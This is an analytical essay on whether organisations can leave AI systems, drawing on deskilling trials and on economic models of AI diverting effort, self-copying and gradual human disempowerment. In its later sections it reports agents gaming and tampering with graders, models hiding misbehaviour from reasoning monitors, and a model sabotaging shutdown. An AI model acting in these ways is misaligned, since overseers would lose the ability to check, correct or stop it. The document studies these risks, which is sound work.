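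The framework doesn't measure dependence, because its equations are shorthand for relationships and have no estimated values. Its two examples, Spain and Chile, are illustrations. Herrera says it still needs indicators and a method for assessing particular projects. Almost any large AI data centre would show the signs that concern money, equipment and expected productivity, so the most informative sign is whether organisations depend on it. Herrera gives no threshold for that dependence, and no way to calculate what leaving would cost or who would be better off afterwards.

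## Can organisations that rely on AI switch or go back?

The cost of leaving an AI system depends on what replaces it. The oven maker could buy a similar system from another supplier, install a different type of AI, or give the work back to people.

| Where the work goes | What the oven maker has to redo | What it can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Another supplier of similar AI | Data formats, links to its forty suppliers, instructions to the model, tests on its own ovens | Most of its procedures and its technicians' general knowledge |
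| A different type of AI, such as simple camera checks in place of an agent that runs the line | All of that, plus sensors, training data and the rules on who approves what | Some of its data, and a staff sized for automated production |
| People | Hiring, training, and every procedure that assumes a machine does the work | Little, unless some of the old inspectors and planners still work there |

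### Changing supplier

DoorDash, the American food delivery company, has given one of the few public estimates of how long it would take to replace or stop using AI models. It uses Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. DoorDash told congressional investigators that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months, but that it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. The lawmakers disapprove of these models, so DoorDash had a reason to make dropping them sound easy.

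Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair the two House committees behind the investigation, were more pessimistic in November 2026. In their foreword to the joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they write that replacing AI models "can take months of work". *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports them as warning that removing Chinese models once they were entrenched would take several years and cost taxpayers billions, but in the foreword those estimates refer to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace.

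Switching could plausibly take years across the whole economy, because many users don't know which model they depend on. Anysphere built the model behind its coding tool, Cursor, on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and customers learned this only after an independent developer identified it. But open weights loosen a supplier's hold, because a company can keep running a model it has downloaded even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions.

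Surveys from 2025 suggest that companies changed models often and suppliers rarely. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders and found that 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier in the past year, 23 per cent had changed nothing and 11 per cent had changed supplier. In a survey of 100 technology executives by Andreessen Horowitz, 37 per cent said their companies used five or more models. A company may use one model for code and another for customer letters, however, so using several doesn't mean it could easily move a task between them. Fortune (2026) reported in July that firms were trying Chinese models on separate tasks without moving everything at once.

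Much larger shifts are possible where switching is easy. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through a single connection. Chinese models handled an average of 11 per cent of its US corporate traffic over twelve months, then more than 30 per cent every week from 8 February, according to the Italian business site Startmag. These customers had already chosen a service that makes switching easy, so a factory with its own sensors and contracts would probably move much more slowly. Individual migrations are harder to judge. The Wire China (2025) reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya moved a company's work from Amazon's Bedrock service to a Moonshot model and praised the model's performance, but his praise doesn't show what the move cost.

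Customers sometimes have to switch because a model is withdrawn. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both for every customer. They stayed offline for more than two weeks, according to a July report by Fortune (2026). Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers could fall back on those without changing supplier. Switching would have been much harder if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models.

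### How falling prices affect switching

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Earlier estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and about 3-fold on a second.

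Suppose the oven maker pays $130,000 a year for a model that schedules deliveries, and a year later a rival offers one that is just as good for $10,000. If testing the new model and rewriting the instructions costs $60,000, switching pays for itself in six months. But if the present vendor cuts its own price to $10,000, switching to the rival would save nothing. Even a free model would then take six years to recover the $60,000, so price would no longer be much of a reason to switch.

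Cheaper AI also makes it more expensive to go back to people. If two planners could do the same work for $150,000 a year, replacing the model with them would cost an extra $20,000 a year at the model's old price and $140,000 at the new one. So falling prices make it easier for the oven maker to leave its supplier but harder for it to stop using AI.

### Changing to another type of AI

There is much less evidence on changing the type of AI. One fairly mild change is to stop renting a general model and run a smaller one in-house. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. A business that Fortune interviewed put the price of suitable hardware at around $30,000, which is small compared with the cost of rebuilding a production line.

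The oven maker would face a bigger change if it replaced an agent that runs the whole line with separate tools for inspection and ordering. It would have to decide again which choices people make, and test how the tools work together. It might also not realise that it needed to change. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a model for predicting sepsis that was already in clinical use when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model ranked the first as the higher risk only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

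### Returning work to people

Having too few staff can prevent an organisation from going back to working without AI, even if nobody has lost any skill. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44 per cent and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. If a clinic let its staff shrink to match, going back would require about 79 per cent more reading time than the remaining staff could provide. The clinic would probably also find fewer cancers without AI, so the lock-in would be mostly good for patients.

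Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that lost skill is a danger in itself. They define "AI lock-in" as excessive reliance on AI that erodes human skill, weakens people's ability to work independently and leaves society vulnerable when systems fail. This definition includes the harm, whereas economists use "lock-in" to mean only the difficulty of leaving. They think the process has begun for individuals, societies and nations, and that service failures or geopolitical conflict could make it much worse. Their argument draws on scenarios, so the best test of it is how well people perform without AI after using it.

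In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists (doctors who look for growths in the bowel) in Poland. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. In June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues published *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a Norwegian trial in which 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI.

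| | Before AI | With AI on | Without AI, after exposure | Adjusted odds ratio, after exposure against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | Not part of this comparison | 22.4% | 0.69 |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The Polish figures are the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. The Norwegian figures cover any polyp of at least 5 millimetres. An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors found growths less often after exposure to AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval is in brackets.

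The Polish result would mean that doctors detect adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000. But the study had no control group, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The Norwegian trial found no significant loss, and both of its confidence intervals exclude a loss as large as the Polish one. But it isn't conclusive either, because three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and ordinary learning over two years could have hidden some loss of skill. The experienced doctors did no better with the AI on, so they may never have relied on it.

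Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore fade once people work unaided again, in which case a sudden outage would do more damage than a planned return. Two smaller pieces of evidence also count against lasting harm. Okumura and colleagues, whom the Norwegian paper cites, found that unassisted detection held steady over three years of AI use. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

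Experiments outside medicine have found larger effects, mostly among people who were still learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 secondary school students. Compared with the control group, those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 per cent better in mathematics practice, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. Students whose version of the tool gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. In a reading test with 168 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that participants solved 76 per cent of the final problems after losing their AI help, while people who never had it solved 89 per cent. The test measured performance just after the AI was removed, and lost motivation may explain part of the drop. For the oven maker, these results are more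 relevant to new technicians who have never checked an oven unaided than to its old inspectors.

Some loss of skill can be worth accepting. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the example of calculators, which have weakened mental arithmetic but are reliable and rarely cause serious errors. In the theoretical model of Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo (*A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling*, 2025), the best amount of reliance depends on how often the task comes up, how fast the skill fades and how often AI is available. As a rough illustration, suppose AI raises detection by 9 percentage points when it is available, the low end of the gains in the two colonoscopy trials that Sánchez reviews, and relying on AI lowers detection by 6 points when it is unavailable. Average detection then improves if AI is available more than 40 per cent of the time.

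People may also keep more of their skill if they regularly work without AI. In a simulation from *The enrichment paradox* (2026), taking a highly capable AI away a quarter of the time raised people's long-run skill from 0.13 to 0.35 on a scale of 0 to 1. The model assumes that practice preserves skill, so it can't confirm that real workers would benefit as much.

An organisation may lose skills even if individuals keep theirs. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that managers often expect human ability to return once they remove a system, but experienced staff may have left and taken unwritten knowledge with them. It cites a 2018 case study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of an accounting firm that gave up its software for tracking fixed assets. The accountants found they no longer fully understood the work and had to relearn it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation can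 keep the legal right to switch a system off but be unable to exercise that right because it has no workable alternative. Fallback systems, retained experts and rehearsed transitions would make the right easier to exercise.

### Companies and schools that reversed course

The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again, starting with a small pilot, so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant, which the company said was doing the work of 853 agents by November.

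Commonwealth Bank of Australia went back more fully, but on a smaller scale. In July 2025, it announced that a voice bot would replace 45 customer service jobs. The staff's union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to cope. In August, the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs. Most of the cost of a return is in hiring and training, which the bank avoided because it reversed the decision before the staff had left.

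Schools have more experience of going back and forth. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023 and lifted the restriction four months later. Los Angeles launched a chatbot for students and parents in March 2024, then switched it off within months when the supplier collapsed, after paying about $3 million of a $6 million contract. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Education Week, 2026) reports that both districts announced new restrictions on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while the Los Angeles moratorium applies to all students. Both are too new to show whether they will last. Schools can stop using AI fairly easily because their teachers still know how to teach without it, but schools can't prevent students from using it at home.

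Announced reversals are a biased sample. A company that wants to go back but can't because it has lost its staff has no reversal to announce, so the easy cases are the ones that become public. Others may rehire quietly to avoid embarrassment, which would make reversals look rarer than they are. Some companies blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway, and when they hire again, they aren't reversing automation. A better estimate of how often organisations can go back would come from following every organisation that automated the same task in the same year, including those that tried to return the work to people and failed.

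## Would competition keep AI-run production serving people?

A company that can't easily give work back to people depends on its AI to keep doing what customers will pay for. The usual argument is that competition will ensure this, because a firm whose AI wastes electricity or makes things nobody wants has higher costs than its rivals and must eventually change or close. In 2021, Zillow, an American property website that had started buying and reselling houses, discovered that its pricing software had led it to overpay for thousands of them. It wrote off hundreds of millions of dollars and shut that business down.

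Economists have a formal version of this argument, the first welfare theorem. It shows that under certain conditions, including perfect competition and no externalities, a market outcome can't be changed to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask what happens to such results when AI systems make the decisions. The theorem does not imply that markets serve everybody, since goods go to those who can pay, and refiners sold leaded petrol at a profit for decades. A further worry is that AI may direct resources away from what its owners want, and that prices may fail to stop it.

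### Machines that make more machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines and a fixed supply of electricity produce everything. Output can become either consumer goods or new machines, and every machine wears out after one period. Each machine's software determines the split. It first makes *h* copies of the machine, including the software, and turns any remaining output into consumer goods. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always switch it off.

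In an efficient economy *h* is 1, and each machine replaces itself exactly once. Suppose *H* machines sharing the electricity produce 400*H*/(100 + *H*) units. A hundred machines produce 200 units, of which 100 replace the old machines and 100 go to people, which is the most they can get. Three hundred machines produce 300 units, 50% more, but people get nothing because all 300 go into replacing machines.

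If buyers know exactly what software a machine contains, prices can prevent this. A machine that makes 1.01 copies of itself sells for nothing, and so do its copies. A firm running it would have to make more than one worthless copy before producing anything it could sell. The firm would lose money, so it would leave the machine off. Other sets of prices are possible in this market, and some would let the machine spread, so transparency allows a good outcome but doesn't guarantee one.

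Now suppose buyers see only a noisy reading of how many copies a machine made. Ordinary machines make one copy, and the error is never larger than 1, so any reading up to 2 looks normal and earns the normal price. A machine whose software has changed slightly, so that it makes 1.01 copies, gives itself away only when the error is within 0.01 of its maximum. If the probability of an error falls in a straight line to zero at that maximum, the chance of this is 0.01²/2, or 0.00005. Even if firms scrap every copy that they detect, the altered machines multiply each generation by

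1.01 × (1 − 0.00005) ≈ 1.00995.

The reproductive gain is 0.01, while the market penalty is on the order of 0.01², or 0.0001. A deviation a tenth as large would have a tenth of the gain but only a hundredth of the penalty, so a small enough deviation always spreads. In this example, the altered machines double every 70 generations while the ordinary ones only replace themselves.

Better monitoring slows the process. If the largest error were 0.01, buyers would catch the 1.01-copy machine half the time, and it would die out. A machine making 1.0001 copies would still spread, but it would need nearly 14,000 generations to double. Ely and Szentes prove that, however accurate the readings are, the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines. Electricity and machines are then both free, so no firm loses money by carrying on. This resembles the "Production Web", a scenario in which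 automated companies mainly supply one another.

The weakest assumption in this argument is that machines install their own software in new machines and people can't rewrite it. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich criticise a similar argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects natural selection to give AI systems a drive to preserve themselves and acquire resources. They reply that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. When a developer chooses which model to copy and retrains it when it misbehaves, the process is more like dog breeding than natural selection. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

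The result also depends on how accurately buyers can measure. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1.01 machine 5 per cent of the time, which would outweigh its 1 per cent gain. Buyers could also pool their readings, which the model doesn't allow. In the example with errors of up to 1, the average of 10,000 readings from machines with the same software would almost always be accurate to within 0.01.

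### Agents that work for a score

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies how prices affect an AI's behaviour when its objective is fixed, leaving out natural selection. The paper cites a later version of Ely and Szentes' paper, from December 2025. In Pinter's model, each firm gives an AI agent some computing capacity, *A*. The agent diverts an amount *b* to raising a score that is worth nothing to the firm, and uses the rest for production. For example, the oven maker's inspection agent might use its computing time to predict which ovens an auditor will recheck, instead of looking for faults in all of them.

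The agent chooses *b* to maximise

*m* × profit(*A* − *b*) + ψ log(1 + *b*/*b*₀).

Here ψ is the weight on the score, and *b*₀ determines how quickly further diversion stops paying. The share of profit that the firm expects to keep is *m*. It is below 1 because diversion anywhere in the economy raises the chance, *q*, of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output. If a fraction ρ of output survives such a loss, then *m* = 1 − (1 − ρ)*q*. An agent that diverts some capacity stops at the point where

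*m* × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = ψ/(*b*₀ + *b*).

Prices restrain diversion through the left-hand side. When many agents divert capacity, firms have a smaller amount of useful AI for their staff to work with, so demand for workers falls and wages drop. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI more profitable, which draws some capacity back into production. But more diversion also makes a common loss more likely and lowers *m*. The loss doesn't reduce the agent's score, so diversion becomes relatively more attractive. When this effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle at either low or high diversion.

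In Pinter's illustration, a common loss destroys 99 per cent of output, and there are three equilibria. The last two columns follow from Pinter's equations, with output set to 100 when nothing is diverted.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Output before any loss | Expected output left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99 | 86 |
| 35% | 83% | 92 | 16 |
| 87% | 99% | 66 | 1.5 |

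The equilibrium in the middle row is a threshold, much like the one between Caballero's two steady states. Small errors in the agents' expectations grow around it but shrink around the other two equilibria. The weight on the score is 0.023 in this example. If it rose above about 0.027, only the high-diversion equilibrium would remain, and the weight would have to fall below about 0.017 to eliminate that equilibrium. An economy might therefore need a much larger correction to escape high diversion than to avoid it, although Pinter doesn't model how an economy moves between equilibria.

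Pinter then lets owners choose how much AI capacity to install. Each owner takes wages and the common risk as given. When they all expand, wages rise, the return on useful work falls, and agents divert more. This makes a common loss more likely, which harms everyone and encourages still more diversion. In a one-sector example, owners install 1 unit of capacity, but 0.86 units would maximize human welfare, measured by consumption.

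With two sectors, firms can install too little AI capacity in one of them. Suppose customers need both software and devices, and the AI agents in the software sector divert a lot of capacity from useful work. More AI capacity in the device sector makes devices plentiful and software relatively scarce. Software prices rise, and the software agents return some of the diverted capacity to useful work. Device makers don't receive this benefit, so they ignore it when deciding how much AI capacity to install. In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert 61 per cent of capacity in one sector and 0.25 per cent in the other, and the effect of a small tax on AI capacity depends on which sector pays it.

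| Sector that pays the tax | Change in total diversion, per unit of tax | Change in welfare, per unit of tax |
|---|---|---|
| The one with heavy diversion | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| The one with little diversion | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| Both | −0.256 | +0.022 |

A tax on both sectors raised welfare in all 27 variants Pinter tried, but the gain was tiny. A tax equal to 10 per cent of the average marginal cost of installing capacity helps people about as much as a 0.047 per cent rise in consumption. The case for expanding the device sector disappears if customers can easily replace one product with the other. At the labour share in Pinter's example, this happens once the elasticity of substitution reaches 3.5.

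Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make the score harder to game. If all firms verify more, useful output grows and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes part of the improvement. So extra verification doesn't always leave people better off. In the one-sector model, though, moving a little money from AI capacity into verification helps people, because better control makes up for the smaller capacity while diversion and the common risk both fall.

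For more realistic numbers, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, to provide estimates for a hypothetical group of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1 and 7 per cent of capacity, that the chance of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent, and that there is no second, high-diversion equilibrium. These figures are very weak evidence that the danger is mild, because the low diversion comes mostly from the language models' assumptions, and two of the 36 other scenarios they supplied put the chance of a common loss at 68 and 83 per cent.

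The model's weakest assumption is that the agent's objective includes the firm's profit. Wages and prices affect the agent only through that profit. An agent trained only to raise its score would divert capacity from useful work no matter how much that work was worth, and the owner would have to notice the lost output and replace the agent.

### AI that people choose to restore

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) also applies natural selection to AI, but in its model selection can favour AI that helps people. The model has families of AI systems that share software and infrastructure, so a single fault or power failure can stop a whole family. This happens in each training cycle with probability *p*. Each copy either helps people, which takes a share *c* of the resources it could have used to make new copies, or puts everything into copying. After a failure,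 people restore helpful copies with probability *s* and unhelpful ones with probability 1 − *s*.

A family with no helpful copies grows fastest in normal times. But if it relies on people for repairs, and people judge perfectly, the first failure destroys it. Helpful copies work like insurance, costing a little in each normal cycle and saving part of the family after a failure. Growth compounds, so one disaster can cancel many good cycles, and the families that come to dominate are those that buy the right amount of insurance. Their share of helpful copies is

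*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *k*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. Here *k* is the AI's capacity to repair itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to repair it. With a 2 per cent chance of failure and a 10 per cent cost of helping, the formula gives these results:

| How often people judge correctly (*s*) | AI's own repair capacity (*k*) | Share of helpful copies |
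|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 100% | 20.4% | 0 |

Even if AI can't repair itself at all, selection favours helpful AI only when people judge correctly more often than [(1 − *p*)*c* + *p*]/[(1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*], which is 85.5 per cent here. Even if people judge perfectly, *k* must stay below *p*/[(1 − *p*)*c*], or 20.4 per cent. The incentive to be helpful can therefore disappear before AI is fully independent, once it is about a fifth as good at repairing itself as people are.

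Growing autonomy can push AI past that limit in two ways. First, families can put resources into repairing themselves. Once self-repair gives more protection per unit of resources than helping people does, selection switches abruptly from favoring help to favoring self-repair. Second, the number of AI systems can outgrow the number of people available to repair them. Each system then gets less human help, and *k* rises even if the technology stays the same.

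People may also stop judging AI systems carefully, because whoever checks which ones are helpful does the work while everybody shares the benefit. Lo and Zhao find that careful judges die out if the benefit is fully shared. They can survive if they keep enough of it for themselves, but only once there are enough of them to influence AI. This is the same kind of coordination problem that kept farmers spraying.

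Punishing unhelpful AI also has limits. If evaluators make mistakes, heavy penalties can favour systems that only appear helpful or that escape control. Restrictions can make AI behave helpfully, but that behaviour can fade once they end.

The two thresholds assume that people give helpful AI nothing extra in normal times, which is doubtful. If rewards make up for what copies lose by helping, selection favours families in which every copy helps. When people judge correctly 90 per cent of the time, the reward must be at least 12.5 per cent of what a copy normally earns. Paying customers already provide a similar reward, but they reward what they like, which may not be good for them or for anyone else.

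### When checking falls behind

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat alignment, meaning how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend, as something that needs constant upkeep. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Their equation can be written as

change in alignment = upkeep − η × (share of tasks AI can do cheaply − share people can afford to check).

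Alignment holds steady only if the gap between the share of tasks AI can do and the share people can check is no larger than upkeep divided by η. Upkeep includes people's safety work and what AI learns from human data, and η is the speed at which unchecked AI drifts. If upkeep adds 0.02 a year and η is 0.1, the largest sustainable gap is 0.2, as when AI can do 70 per cent of tasks and people can check 50 per cent. If AI's share rises to 90 per cent and people's stays the same, alignment falls by 0.02 a year.

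Competition tends to widen the gap. Computing gets cheaper, but checking takes experts' time, and automation removes the junior jobs in which people become experts. A firm will use unchecked AI if doing so saves it more than its share of the likely damage. It could have another AI system do the checking, but similar systems may miss the same faults. Catalini and colleagues count Zillow's losses as an early warning. The market corrected that mistake because the losses appeared quickly and fell on Zillow. Market pressure would do much less to correct a security flaw that surfaced five years later in other companies' systems. The threshold Catalini and colleagues use is helpful for thinking about the problem, but they assume the drift rather than estimate it from data.

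### What AI systems have done so far

Of these mechanisms, the diversion of effort towards a score has the most support from observed behaviour. Pinter cites experiments in which coding agents exploited their tests without doing the intended work. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so some of the harm fell on another firm, as in Pinter's model. But this evidence doesn't show whether prices restrain such behaviour. To test that, researchers would have to measure whether agents divert less effort when useful work becomes more valuable.

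Some evidence also fits Lo and Zhao's warning about penalties. In a 2025 experiment they cite, researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour and continued it. Instructions can work better than penalties, at least in simple cases. Catalini and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials, but in only 7 after researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

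People can decide which AI models survive, but there is little evidence that they restore the ones that help them most. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying customers within days because so many people had complained. Four months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the same model because it flattered users too much, so popularity is a poor guide to which systems deserve restoring.

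Ely and Szentes' model has the least support, because people still choose which AI systems to copy and what software to install. That could change if AI takes over more of the design and training of its successors. Their calculation would then be a reason to worry about small, inherited deviations, even when the tests for large ones work well.

### Whether early investment changes the outcome

| Model | What restrains AI | When the restraint fails | Worst outcome | Does early investment matter? |
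|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ely and Szentes | Low prices for machines that copy themselves too much | Buyers can't observe the software perfectly | No consumption | Not for the final outcome |
| Pinter | The profit from useful work | The common risk or the weight on the score is too high | High diversion and very little consumption | Yes, while the capacity lasts |
| Lo and Zhao | Dependence on people for repairs | People judge badly, or AI can repair itself | Human extinction | Yes, it can decide the outcome |
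| Catalini and colleagues | Human checking and safety work | AI's abilities outrun checking | High measured output but little of use to people | Yes, if it erodes expertise |

In Ely and Szentes' model, the economy ends up in the same state however much anyone invests at the start, so the outcome is not path dependent, even though it would be extremely hard to leave. The outcome depends on whether people can see and change the software, which they could start doing at any time before the altered machines take over.

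In Pinter's one-sector model, more AI capacity usually means more diversion, but the effect need not last. In a version that runs over many periods, losing 20 per cent of income cuts the next period's AI capacity by 20 per cent. The chance of a further loss then falls from 4.9 to 3.0 per cent, and climbs again as owners rebuild. But all capacity in that version wears out after one period, so it can't show the effect of a data hall with a 25-year lease.

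In Lo and Zhao's model, a larger human population can repair more AI systems, which favours helpful AI, which in turn helps the population grow. This loop can also run in reverse, so early events matter most. They simulated two histories with the same starting conditions, in which AI could partly repair itself. In one, five failures in the first human generation slowed the growth of AI long enough for helpful behaviour to become common, and both populations grew. In the other, there was only one failure, AI multiplied faster, and the human population declined towards zero. Rapid early investment could have the same effect as having so few failures. In 52 per cent of 1,000 random histories, AI became helpful enough to sustain human population growth within ten human generations. Ten generations is at least 250 years, though, so these simulations are a poor guide to the effects of the data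 centres of 2026.

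## Could production drift away from people's needs, and could that become permanent?

Formal models of how AI systems divert effort or multiply mostly leave out the people who own companies, sit on their boards and write the laws. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, includes these people in its account of how ordinary commercial decisions could leave humans with no control over production, and eventually without food or water.

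### The Production Web

Critch's story begins with software that analyses a company's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers, who soon find that it can direct their staff without them. Companies that automate take business from those that don't, so automation spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives.

The most automated companies can make deals faster than anyone else. They trade more and more with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities, and new manufacturers use robots to build almost anything they need. Together they form a "production web" that can run without outside input. One of them then automates software engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

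Consumers benefit at this stage from plentiful, cheap goods, which makes the change hard to oppose. Regulators enforcing competition law look mainly for harm to consumers and find none. They also have no paper trail to follow, because the companies have switched to digital currencies. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies' facilities for their basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies go on using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until humans can no longer survive.

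Critch tells the story in four versions. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter ones relax their rules or lose influence. All four end the same way because competition keeps the process going no matter who carries out each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where it hardly matters who is in front. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person rejoins them.

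Reforming or closing one company would therefore achieve little, since a rival would take its place. Critch wants AI systems to have good goals, but also wants companies and countries to find ways to compete less fiercely. The story is an illustration and gives no evidence of how likely each step is. The part about looser rules is the most familiar, because a developer barred from building a data centre in one Ohio town can already try the next town.

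### Who would receive the proceeds?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the story leaves out the shareholders. A company whose AI served its owners would automate just as quickly and trade in the same web, but would hand over the proceeds when they asked. Competition explains why companies produce and invest so much, but not why people would stop receiving the output. If food or oxygen ran short, AI systems that worked for people would work to secure them.

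Critch replied by describing how a board might lose control. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them, even after it warns that its decisions will suit them less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards can't reach an agreement. Critch also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect. If each of 10,000 successive decisions kept 99.99 per cent of what people valued, and nobody corrected the losses, 37 per cent would remain.

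Christiano considers an AI clearly misaligned if it keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants, and he sees preventing this as the whole purpose of alignment research. The dispute is therefore partly about what "misalignment" means and partly about how much companies would have to give up to keep serving people in a competitive world.

Christiano thought the cost was tiny. In his rough example, the average owner saves 99 per cent of income and one group saves 95 per cent. He estimated that the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. A simple formula gives a smaller loss, of about 31 per cent. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, *s*, the group's wealth multiplies by 10,000^(*s*/0.99).

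| Share of income saved | Growth in the group's wealth | Its share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 100% |
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 80% | 1,700-fold | 17% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |

People who spend little on themselves see their share of wealth shrink very slowly. Even those who spend half their income become 105 times as rich, although they eventually have almost no influence over what the economy does. Whether that matters depends on what people who save more do with their larger share. Christiano thought the most obvious dangers were war and insecure property rights.

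Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but expected organisations that care only about growth to get ahead early, because their simple goals make it easy to strike bargains, while a contract to protect human values is hard to write. Christiano asked why, say, American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate better than their two countries. A firm that gave its knowledge to foreign rivals would lose out to one that sold it. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But any two profitable companies could do that, so the example doesn't explain why growth-minded firms would have an advantage.

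Critch thinks competition would make serving people expensive even if engineers had learned to build AI that does what its owner wants, but Christiano disagrees. Another researcher, Carl Shulman, sided with Christiano, arguing that truthful AI advisers would warn the few governments powerful enough to force a slowdown. Critch still saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a race between cultures that ends in human extinction this century. These were personal estimates from 2021, and neither side had data on what it costs a company to keep people in charge.

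### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to governments and culture. It argues that people influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting products, and also without intending to, because the systems have always needed their work and cooperation. AI could weaken both kinds of influence, and the second is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

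| | Why it has needed people | What changes if AI does the work | How the change can spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Pay for work is about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70% | Workers earn less, so their spending guides less of production | Companies use their profits to influence laws and opinion |
| State | It needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers | It can live on taxes from AI profits, and automated forces don't refuse orders | It gains more control over incomes and information |
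| Culture | Ideas spread through people, so those that ruin their communities tend to die out | AI can produce and spread ideas by itself | New beliefs change what people buy and how they vote |

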